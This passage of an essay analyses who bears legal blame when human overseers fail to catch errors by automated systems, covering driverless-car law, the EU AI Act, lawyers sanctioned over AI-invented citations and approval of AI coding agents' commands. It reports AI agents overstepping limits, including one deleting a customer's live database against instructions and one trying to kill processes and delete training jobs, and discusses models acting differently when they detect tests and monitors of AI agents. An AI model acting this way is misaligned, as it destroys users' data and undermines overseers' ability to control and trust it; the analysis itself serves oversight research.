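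In Germany, the victim's compensation doesn't depend on the supervisor's fault. The car's owner, usually the operating company, is strictly liable for deaths and injuries, up to €10 million per accident, and its compulsory insurance must also cover the supervisor. This moves most of the financial risk to the company, but individuals still bear the criminal risk.

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn and found no driver to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, police in the state have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the state's motor vehicle department. The notice gives evidence to the department that controls the company's permit, but it is not a fine and doesn't determine who pays for a crash. If a safety driver is in the seat, California treats that person as the car's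 operator.

| Type of car | Who answers for the driving | Who compensates a crash victim | The overseer's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, authorised, with a person in charge (from 2027) | The authorised company, to its regulator | The car's insurer | Immune from driving offences, with exceptions |
| Britain, authorised, with nobody in charge (from 2027) | The authorised company and a licensed operator | The car's insurer | No special immunity for remote staff |
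| Britain, trial car | The safety driver | The car's insurer | Ordinary driving offences apply |
| Germany, driverless | The owner, manufacturer and technical supervisor, each for their own duties | The owner's insurer | Insured against claims, but open to prosecution for negligence |
| California, driverless | The manufacturer, to the motor vehicle department | Whoever is liable under ordinary civil law | No special immunity for remote staff |
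| California, test car | The safety driver, and the company as permit holder | Whoever is liable under ordinary civil law | Ordinary tickets and charges apply |

The British immunity does not cover remote staff because a user-in-charge has to be in the car. Someone who only responds to a car's requests for guidance may not be driving, so they may not need immunity from driving offences. They could still be liable for more general crimes, such as manslaughter.

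### What the EU requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act regulates many more kinds of software. Its rules on human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used for hiring, credit and policing, and will probably cover many clinicians who check diagnostic software. Ordinary content moderation is not on the high-risk list, and self-driving cars fall mostly under separate EU vehicle rules.

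Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, the Act's term for the developer, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The design must let them understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer, the company using the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Regulators can fine either company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but these articles create no fine for the overseer.

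When a system identifies someone remotely, such as by their face, the Act requires at least two qualified people to confirm the match separately before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone, but separate checks may work better than two people sharing a screen.

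None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's division of duties between developers and deployers doesn't match the causes of automation bias. Developers control the interface, but deployers control workload, training and the working environment. Only Article 14, which sets duties for developers, mentions the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 26 implies a similar duty for deployers, which is plausible because an overseer who doesn't know about automation bias isn't well trained.

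They also fear that developers will try to meet the duty just by putting a warning in the manual. Such a warning might help, since people in *Check the box!* checked an AI's ratings more after being warned about errors. But it would also give the company a record that the overseer knew about the danger. A developer trying to avoid penalties might even encourage overseers to reject the AI's output too often, and the extra mistakes would harm deployers and the public.

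Enforcement will be difficult because one wrong approval could come from bias, haste or an honest difference of opinion, and psychologists usually need many decisions to tell these apart. Sometimes nobody can say what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system that invites four of ten men and three of ten women to an interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the 80% the developer set as its fairness threshold. The overseer may still think the process was fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't depend on the developer's threshold.

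Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who review working conditions, including the time stamps on decisions. This would help overseers because the experts would examine the workload the employer set as well as the employee's mistake.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does more to change who pays. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect without proof of negligence. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, welcomes its presumption in favour of victims who can't explain how a complex AI system harmed them. To benefit from that presumption, a victim must still show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

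Another rule in the directive could matter more to overseers: a third party's mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim, even if it contributed to the harm. Suppose defective diagnostic software and an inattentive doctor both miss a tumour, and the patient loses €200,000. The patient can claim the full amount from the manufacturer, which may then try to recover part of it from the hospital. The doctor's mistake therefore protects the manufacturer less than it would in American states where each defendant pays only its own share.

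The directive doesn't cover a hospital that merely uses the software, or a bank whose software unfairly refuses someone a loan. The European Commission proposed a separate law to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Whether a competent overseer is safer from blame

The duty to appoint a competent person could protect that person or help incriminate them. Suppose a bank asks an employee to check 400 credit decisions in an eight-hour day, or one every 72 seconds. The software is biased against people from certain districts, and the employee approves its refusals. The bank's file shows that the employee took a course on automation bias and had authority to overrule the software.

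If investigators stop there, the employee looks like a qualified person who neglected the job. But if they ask whether the bank also provided the "necessary support", the 72 seconds become evidence against the bank. The AI Act doesn't stop the bank from firing the employee in the meantime, nor does it give the employee immunity from national criminal law.

An overseer's authority to overrule software can also exist only on paper. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes American doctors who must consult software before prescribing opioids. The company behind one widely used risk score insists that the score doesn't replace the doctor's judgement. But a doctor who prescribes to a patient with a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing, and so has a strong reason to follow the score even when it looks wrong.

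Crootof and colleagues warned that the 2021 draft of the AI Act might leave overseers to take the blame. The draft required deployers to follow the developer's instructions but not to train overseers, give them authority or prevent fatigue, so nobody was responsible for the person and the machine together. Article 26 of the final Act partly fixes this by requiring that overseers have training, authority and support, but it doesn't limit their hours or workload or make the deployer liable for their mistakes.

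The appointment would protect overseers better if deployers had to record how long each decision took and measure how many errors, planted as tests, their staff caught. If most of the bank's checkers missed most of the planted errors, the bank would find it hard to blame one checker for missing a real error.

### Laws that reward adding a powerless human

Crootof and colleagues argue that existing law encourages companies to add a human overseer. If courts hold whoever made the final decision liable, a developer benefits from having a human make it, even one with "no effective means of affecting the actual decision".

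Regulation can have the same effect. Under a 2016 American law, software that advises a clinician can avoid review as a medical device if the clinician can independently examine the basis for its advice. A team at Duke University worked with regulators to make sure its system for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, qualified for this exemption. That may have been sensible for the sepsis system, but other developers could use the exemption for software that clinicians have no time to question.

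EU data protection law restricts significant decisions made "solely" by automated means. A company may try to avoid the restrictions by adding a person at the end of the process, but courts don't have to accept this. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) discusses the case of SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. The EU's highest court held that producing such a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, even though someone at the lender formally decides.

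*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, people mostly can't do the oversight the policies expect. Second, the policies still make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable, and allow agencies and vendors to shift responsibility to frontline staff. For example, a welfare office could answer complaints about a bad algorithm by saying that a caseworker always makes the final decision.

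Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and present evidence that its plan for human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the justification through a democratic process before the agency could use the algorithm. Before anyone is harmed, the agency would have to consider whether a caseworker can catch the algorithm's errors, instead of a court considering it afterwards.

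Green's first finding seems too broad for some jobs. In the study of brain scans, a second radiologist caught most of the bleeds that the software had flagged and the first radiologist had missed. A hospital could use such evidence to pass Green's test. Public review seems less practical for the thousands of private companies that buy AI, and few people would have time to read their plans. It would be easier for regulators to require the evidence but not the vote.

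### Making an unworkable job the firm's own negligence

Htin's proposal would work through ordinary negligence law. A deployer would be negligent if it put a person in the loop without designing the job around what people can do. The deployer would have to give the overseer usable explanations, show when the system was uncertain, and train staff on how the system fails as well as how it normally works.

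Htin uses the Learned Hand formula to decide what care is reasonable. Under this formula, a company is negligent if it fails to take a precaution that costs less than the harm the precaution would be expected to prevent. The robot company would therefore be negligent if it ran its robots with only one operator, and it couldn't defend itself by arguing that its own share of the loss was too small to justify a second.

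Vicarious liability leaves a gap when an attentive operator had no time to react. Htin's approach could close this gap by letting the victim sue the company for designing a job in which nobody could have reacted in time.

The formula can also show that the overseer wasn't negligent. Htin gives the example of software that finds tumours from patterns invisible to the human eye. A doctor can't verify such a finding by looking harder at the scan, so the doctor isn't careless for failing to verify it. The hospital could still be negligent if it relied on the doctor's review as its main safeguard.

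Courts would also presume that a developer was negligent after an unexplained injury, unless it could show it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. Htin prefers this to strict liability, which might discourage developers from releasing free software that anyone can modify. But a developer could complete every document the standard requires and still sell a system that people can't supervise. Requiring tests with real overseers would make the standard much harder to satisfy with paperwork alone.

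*Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) goes further, proposing a US agency for AI and legal duties for developers over design, testing and monitoring. Courts would treat all AI as a product, and people injured through a breach of these duties could sue. A business that licenses AI would have to assess its risks first, and would accept all of them if it skipped the assessment. Individual users would be liable for reckless or intentional harm, but not for negligence.

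Tschider is especially concerned about contracts and manuals that tell users to supervise a product constantly and then limit the company's liability when users fail to do so. Tesla won several lawsuits by arguing that the driver was responsible. Such limits protect a company much less against claims by bystanders, who never agreed to them. In the later Benavides case, the jury found Tesla partly at fault despite the driver's inattention. Tschider's proposal concerns civil claims, so it would not have stopped Arizona from charging Vasquez.

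Chiodo and colleagues want the law to distinguish between overseers who can only stop a machine, those who make one choice at the end, and those who work with it throughout. They favour the last arrangement because the person can question the machine's reasoning during the work. This arrangement also makes blame harder to assign, since an error may come from a long exchange between person and machine.

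Chiodo and colleagues look to British asbestos law for such cases. A worker with mesothelioma, a cancer, often could not prove which of several employers had caused it. In 2006 the House of Lords held that each negligent employer should pay according to how much asbestos it had exposed the worker to. Parliament soon made each of those employers liable for the whole loss in mesothelioma cases, because victims otherwise lost money whenever a former employer had disappeared. In AI cases, a court could divide the loss between the developer and the deployer. Giving the overseer a share would mostly leave the victim with less, because the overseer can seldom pay.

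### Careless overseers, missing humans and unpunished misconduct

People who no longer face legal consequences may pay less attention. No country has tried immunity for overseers on a large scale, so the closest evidence comes from drivers and doctors, and it is mixed. Some American states adopted no-fault car insurance, which limits drivers' liability for accidents. Cohen and Dehejia (2004) found that this increased traffic deaths, but Loughran (2001) found no sign that it made drivers more careless. The medical studies by Frakes and Gruber and by Zabinski and Black also reached different conclusions.

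Drivers and doctors have much more control over what happens than someone watching a machine. Immunity would therefore probably harm an overseer's performance less than theirs, particularly if the employer regularly checks that the overseer is paying attention.

Firms might also respond to liability by removing overseers. Companies already do this when software is faster or cheaper and the law doesn't require a person. Crootof and colleagues report that automated flagging accounted for about 5.7 million of the 6.1 million videos YouTube removed in the first quarter of 2020. This figure is evidence about cost and scale, not firm liability. A closer example is IDx-DR, software that diagnoses eye disease without a doctor's interpretation. It is covered by malpractice insurance because no doctor takes responsibility for the diagnosis.

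A robot company that bore the whole loss would drop a second operator only if employing that person cost more than the harm they prevented. Removing people is more dangerous where harms rarely lead to a claim, as with unfair refusals of credit, because a bank could save the reviewer's wages and never pay for the extra mistakes. Mandatory human review makes more sense in such cases, provided that a regulator checks whether the reviewers catch mistakes.

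None of these laws and proposals gives overseers complete immunity, so they could still be punished for gross misconduct. Tschider would keep overseers liable for recklessness, which might well include watching television at the wheel of a test car. Chiodo and colleagues make an exception for malice and serious negligence, but say designers should still build in protections against such behaviour.

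An exception for "serious negligence" could bring back the uncertainty of Arizona's "gross deviation" standard, since a jury would again have to decide how bad a lapse was. Britain's exceptions are mostly more specific, though no prosecution has tested them yet. A user-in-charge can know before setting off that tampering with the system or ignoring a demand to take over may end their immunity.

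## Human oversight of advanced AI

Britain's rules require a self-driving car to alert the person in the seat when they need to take over. People who supervise AI agents often get no such alert. These programs carry out long tasks largely on their own, for example by writing code, running commands or sending emails, and the overseer may have to work out which of several hundred steps to question.

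Engineers approve commands before a coding agent runs them, analysts read transcripts of AI sessions that monitoring software has flagged, and lawyers sign documents that an AI has drafted. Engineers and analysts mainly risk losing their jobs. Lawyers can also lose their licences, and American courts have imposed professional sanctions in more than a hundred cases.

### Approving an agent's commands

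Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, these requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests to run commands. Most commands are safe, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. They may read plans more carefully, or they may find more in them to disagree with.

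Anthropic measured attention directly in a coding study with 1,053 hired professional testers. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% when the command appeared early in a session to about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

Anthropic also ran the same commands through "auto mode", in which a second program, called a classifier, checks each action and blocks risky ones. The classifier blocked 89% of the commands. The published figures show how often the testers and the classifier caught the same commands.

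| | Tester rejected the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both the testers and the classifier, the testers would have stopped only six commands that the classifier missed. In practice they might have stopped fewer, because people who know that software is also checking may pay less attention.

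Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, and it benefits when customers let agents run for longer. The testers were also working on code they didn't own, so missing a dangerous command wouldn't have hurt them. An engineer protecting their own company's database would probably catch more dangerous commands, but even someone who caught three times as many would miss most of them.

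The pattern was similar in real sessions. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety software had flagged, 6.3% of those with human approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose the mode, so the tasks may have differed.

An engineer who approves one dangerous command has therefore done what most of the testers did. That would be a good defence against a charge of criminal negligence, but it would do little to stop an employer from firing the engineer.

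Anthropic found that 62% of users had also switched off some of the checks at some point, either by bypassing permission requests or by telling the agent not to ask again about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). After an accident, a log of that choice would look bad for the engineer. But when most users do the same thing, the design of the requests is probably a large part of the problem.

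In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai describes opening three or four sessions at once and checking in when necessary. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. The user then has to judge the hardest cases after a long time without watching, which is the problem Bainbridge described in 1983.

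Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is a sensible extra check, but the company's own study suggests that people will catch few mistakes if they have to review many commands. The advice could also help a developer argue that the customer should have noticed the mistake, just as medical AI companies point to instructions for doctors to check every scan.

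### Reading flagged transcripts

Many AI agents work too fast for anyone to follow. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that companies typically use one AI agent to monitor another's actions and reasoning text. A warning from the monitor can trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review, according to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026).

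Published figures on how many transcripts these reviewers read are hard to find. Suppose a company runs 200,000 sessions a day and its monitor flags 1% of them. At four minutes each, reading the 2,000 flagged transcripts takes about 17 analysts working eight-hour shifts. If 20 of the transcripts show serious misconduct, each analyst sees roughly one a day among more than a hundred false alarms.

The company could halve the work by making the monitor less sensitive. The analysts would then never see some of the serious cases, just as content moderators never see posts that nobody has flagged. If one of those cases caused harm, nothing in the records would implicate the analysts. But if an analyst dismissed a flagged case too quickly, the record would show their name and how long they spent on it, and it might not name the manager who decided how many analysts to hire.

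### Lawyers who sign AI-drafted work

Courts have punished many more lawyers than safety drivers for failing to check a machine. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database called *AI Hallucination Cases*, which lists decisions in which someone relied on material that an AI had invented, usually citations of cases that don't exist. It listed 1,455 decisions in May 2026 and, according to the legal data vendor Vaquill (2026), 2,184 by 10 October. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), also from October, cites a tracker with 2,203 court matters, 1,264 of them from 2026.

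Most American entries involve people representing themselves. Vaquill counted 587 that involved lawyers, including 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to October. Only 116 of the 587 record a professional sanction, and 158 record a payment. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, though some payments include the other side's legal fees. Many of the remaining decisions ended in a warning.

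Suspensions can be much more serious than these fines. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer for two years, according to Scottish Legal News' *ECtHR bars Romanian lawyer for two years over AI-generated citations*. In November, Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had been dishonest about four invented cases. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that the lawyer had also neglected clients, so the AI citations don't explain the whole penalty.

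These lawyers had much more control than most people in a moral crumple zone. They could look up a citation in minutes, and they usually had days to do it, so blaming them seems fair in most cases.

It is less clear whether the penalties work. Suppose checking a brief takes two hours that a lawyer could otherwise bill at $300 an hour. Skipping the check saves $600, so a $3,000 fine would deter the lawyer only if they thought they had more than a 20% chance of receiving it. The risk of suspension and embarrassment is probably a stronger deterrent. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) reports that courts have raised penalties because lighter ones didn't stop the problem, but argues that sanctions are uneven and don't address its causes. The growing number of cases doesn't prove that sanctions have no effect, since more lawyers now use AI and judges have learned to look for invented citations.

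Courts have given lawyers a reason to admit mistakes. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. In Colorado, a lawyer named Crabill noticed the invented cases before a hearing, didn't tell the judge, and falsely blamed an intern. The disciplinary judge suspended Crabill for a year and a day but put all but 90 days on hold during probation. Nurses have less reason to admit mistakes after the Vaught case, in which prosecutors used the nurse's honest account against her.

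The treatment of law firms fits the economists' predictions better. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a court that ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 personally but spared his firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The court had good reason to hold the lawyer responsible, because he chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and, after learning that some quotations were false, only removed the quotation marks. But if policies and training records protect firms, they have less reason to pay for time to check, which may be what lawyers need most.

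In one recent decision, a judge in Delaware considered a lawyer's working conditions. The judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third had received the document at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway.

Developers hardly appear in these records. In 466 of the 587 American entries, the database lists the AI tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified", so readers cannot tell from it which products invent the most cases. Tools for lawyers can make the same mistakes as general chatbots. *Commit or Abstain?* cites an older test in which commercial legal research tools invented or misdescribed material on 17% to 33% of queries. If courts recorded the product and version, they would help other lawyers and put some pressure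 on the developer, even if the lawyer still paid the fine.

### When a company calls it user error

Amazon has blamed its staff for an accident involving an AI agent. In December 2025 an Amazon cloud service that customers use to track their spending went down for 13 hours in part of China. The *Financial Times* reported two months later that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it had deleted and rebuilt part of the system. Amazon replied that this was "user error, not AI error", because the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

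The explanation may well be accurate, since any program with those permissions could have caused the outage. But Amazon decides how its permissions work, and it later required a second engineer to review access to live systems, which suggests it also saw a weakness in how it had organised the work. However, the new rule will mostly add another person to blame if the second engineer approves requests as readily as Anthropic's testers did.

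Replit responded differently in July 2025, after its coding agent deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, a customer who had told the agent to make no changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called this unacceptable, and the company began separating test databases from live ones. No Replit employee had been operating the agent and could be blamed, and blaming a well-known customer would have been bad publicity. Two cases can't show how companies usually respond, especially since outages that never reach the press may end with an employee being quietly fired.

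### The Minab school strike

A much more serious dispute concerns a strike in Iran. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven, an AI-enabled military system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

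Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and had said that a human makes the final decision.

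An officer may have approved a target that the software correctly displayed from out-of-date records. So even if we know that a human made the final decision, we don't know whether that person could have discovered that the target was a school.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. If 20 teams worked in parallel, each would have had about 29 minutes per target. Planners may also have prepared many of the targets long before the war. To judge whether the review was genuine, investigators would need to know how many people took part, what they saw on their screens, how old the images were and who received the warnings. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

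American law makes it very hard for foreign civilians to sue the military or its contractors over a wartime strike, so civil liability gives the military and its contractors little reason to redesign the reviewer's job. Pressure to do so would have to come from Congress, military discipline or the public, and all three depend on someone publishing the facts.

### How far the comparison with drivers and doctors holds

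An engineer approving an AI agent's commands has some of the same problems as Vasquez. Nearly all the commands are safe, the rare unsafe one looks much like the others, and the engineer can't change how the model works. But engineers often have more control than Vasquez, who couldn't set her car to drive more slowly. They can usually narrow the agent's permissions or have it work on a copy of the data. Employees whose company controls these settings are closer to Vasquez's position.

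A larger difference is that the overseer may be unable to judge the work. Vasquez would have recognised a pedestrian immediately. The self-driving company Nuro now uses agents that do research overnight and return finished code by morning for engineers to review. If an agent produces 10,000 lines and an engineer can carefully read 400 an hour, a full review would take 25 hours, so the engineer will read a sample and rely on automated tests.

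Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that control requires sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening in time. A stop button provides only a way to intervene. An engineer who doesn't understand the code can press it, but has no good way of knowing when to. Htin's argument about tumours that doctors can't see would also apply here, so the company may be negligent even if the engineer isn't.

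The system may also behave differently when there are signs of a test. A hospital can measure how often its diagnostic software is wrong and give doctors the error rate, but such measurements are less reliable if a model can distinguish an evaluation from real work. Chin and colleagues note that Meta's safety policy lists awareness of evaluations and of monitoring among the abilities that could contribute to a loss of control. An overseer who checked a model less closely because it had passed its tests might then have relied on misleading evidence through no fault of their own.

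Monitoring may not fill this gap. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. This could affect blame as well as safety, because if investigators find it harder to establish why an agent acted as it did, the clearest evidence left may be the log showing who approved the action.

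Finally, the loss may be more than anyone can pay. Suppose a developer worth $5 billion could cause a loss of $100 billion, and a safeguard costing $50 million a year would reduce the yearly chance of this by a tenth of a percentage point. The safeguard would prevent $100 million of expected harm a year. But the developer can lose only its $5 billion, so the safeguard would save it just $5 million a year in expected losses. Even full liability wouldn't make the safeguard worth buying. The robot operator with $50,000 in savings had the same problem on a smaller scale.

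The argument about losses applies to existing AI, so it avoids Kroll and colleagues' objection that discussing disasters from hypothetical future AI draws attention away from how real systems fail. Anthropic reports that one of its agents tried to stop processes across about 2,000 computing units and delete training jobs running on hundreds of AI chips before auto mode intervened. A similar mistake at a company that hosts other firms' data could easily cost those firms more than the company is worth.

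### What a sound oversight job would need

Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, a company can't show that oversight works just by naming an overseer and recording approvals. The table lists what effective oversight would plausibly require and how much evidence supports each requirement.

| Requirement | Relevant evidence | Strength |
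|---|---|---|
| Authority to stop the agent | People supervising a drone with only one option felt less responsible and less aware | Weak, because the experiment didn't test whether more authority prevents accidents |
| Enough time and skill to judge the work | Drivers need time to recover after a handoff | Good for driving, very little for agents |
| A limit on the number of decisions | Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early on and 5% after 50 requests | Good evidence of the problem, but nobody tested a limit |
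| Regular planted errors | Anthropic's study revealed failures that an approval rate can't show | Good as a measurement, but the effect on attention is unknown |
| Protection for people who report mistakes | Danish air traffic controllers reported far more incidents once the law protected them | Good for aviation, none for agents |
| Logs that record the company's choices | Mock jurors blamed a radiologist less after learning the software's false alarm rate | Some evidence that it changes blame, none that it prevents harm |

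The case for asking people to make fewer decisions is probably the strongest. A company could ask for approval only when an action is hard to reverse or affects someone outside the team. Kai already works somewhat like this, reviewing the agent's work step by step when it touches other teams. But people who see fewer requests might be more surprised by a dangerous one, so a company should plant errors to test whether they catch more.

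Some decisions shouldn't depend on anyone's attention. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for the head of a research group. If she approved every message, she would save almost no time. They propose that she set rules in advance, including which messages the agent must pass to her, then inspect what it did and revise the rules. Auto mode has a simple rule of this kind. The classifier should never approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

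Besides the overseer's clicks, the logs would need to record who set the agent's permissions, how sensitive the monitor was, how many decisions the company expected each person to make, and what warnings managers had received. Gaube and colleagues distinguish people who correct single outputs from those who watch for patterns over weeks and those who enforce the rules. If the logs cover only the first group, an investigation is likely to find fault only with that group.

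Companies may resist keeping such records, since plaintiffs could use them. They may also avoid planting errors to test their reviewers, because a company that learns its engineers catch one dangerous command in 20 can no longer claim to believe their review works. Anthropic's study has weakened that claim even for companies that don't run such tests. A company that relies only on manual approval can now expect a plaintiff's lawyer to ask why it ignored published evidence that most people miss the dangerous commands.

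### Developer liability in Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which was law as of 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act wouldn't set binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

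The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would do the most to change who pays for harm. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and place government evaluators inside AI companies. If an agent running a customer's payment system drained a stranger's bank account, the stranger could have a claim against the developer without having to identify a careless employee at the customer's company.

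Human approval could complicate such a claim. If an engineer clicked "approve" before the payments went out, the developer might argue that the engineer, not the model, was responsible for the action. If that argument succeeded, it would again reward companies for adding a powerless human. Congress could prevent this by stating that a person's approval doesn't reduce what the developer owes the victim. The EU's new product liability rules treat mistakes by third parties similarly.

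Liability to third parties would also leave some losses uncompensated. It might not help a customer whose own database the agent deleted, and it wouldn't stop that customer from firing the engineer. For losses larger than a developer's total assets, powers to inspect and block models are more useful than liability because they don't depend on the developer being able to pay. Compulsory insurance could help with losses of intermediate size, if insurers were willing to sell it.

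### The case for keeping a named person responsible

Some scholars worry that if only companies are liable, nobody will feel responsible for what an agent does. A large company may treat a fine as a cost of doing business, but a person held responsible for the agent has a reason to ask awkward questions before switching it on.

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) considers AI agents that commit crimes, including by hiring people through online platforms to do physical tasks. The person hired may not know about the crime, and an agent can't legally have criminal intent, so it may be unclear whom to prosecute. Krook would make both users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and punish anyone who knowingly bypasses a model's safeguards. Developers would face strict liability offences for harm to the public.

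Punishing people who deliberately disable safeguards seems reasonable, but strict liability for hired workers doesn't. Someone who accepts $20 to deliver a parcel probably knows less about the plan than anyone else involved. Existing law generally protects people who unknowingly help with a crime, and Krook's proposal would weaken that protection for the workers least able to investigate or refuse the job.

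Baum and colleagues defend a milder kind of responsibility, which is moral rather than criminal. They argue that whoever sets an agent's rules should have to answer for what it does, even if they weren't at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. An employee who merely approves the agent's steps may have had no part in setting those rules.

This is a good reason to keep a named person, provided the company names someone who can change the agent's permissions and the reviewers' workload. Even a senior manager could become a scapegoat, as India's compliance officers might, if the board refused to fund what the job required. A record of the manager's requests and the board's replies would give the manager some protection.
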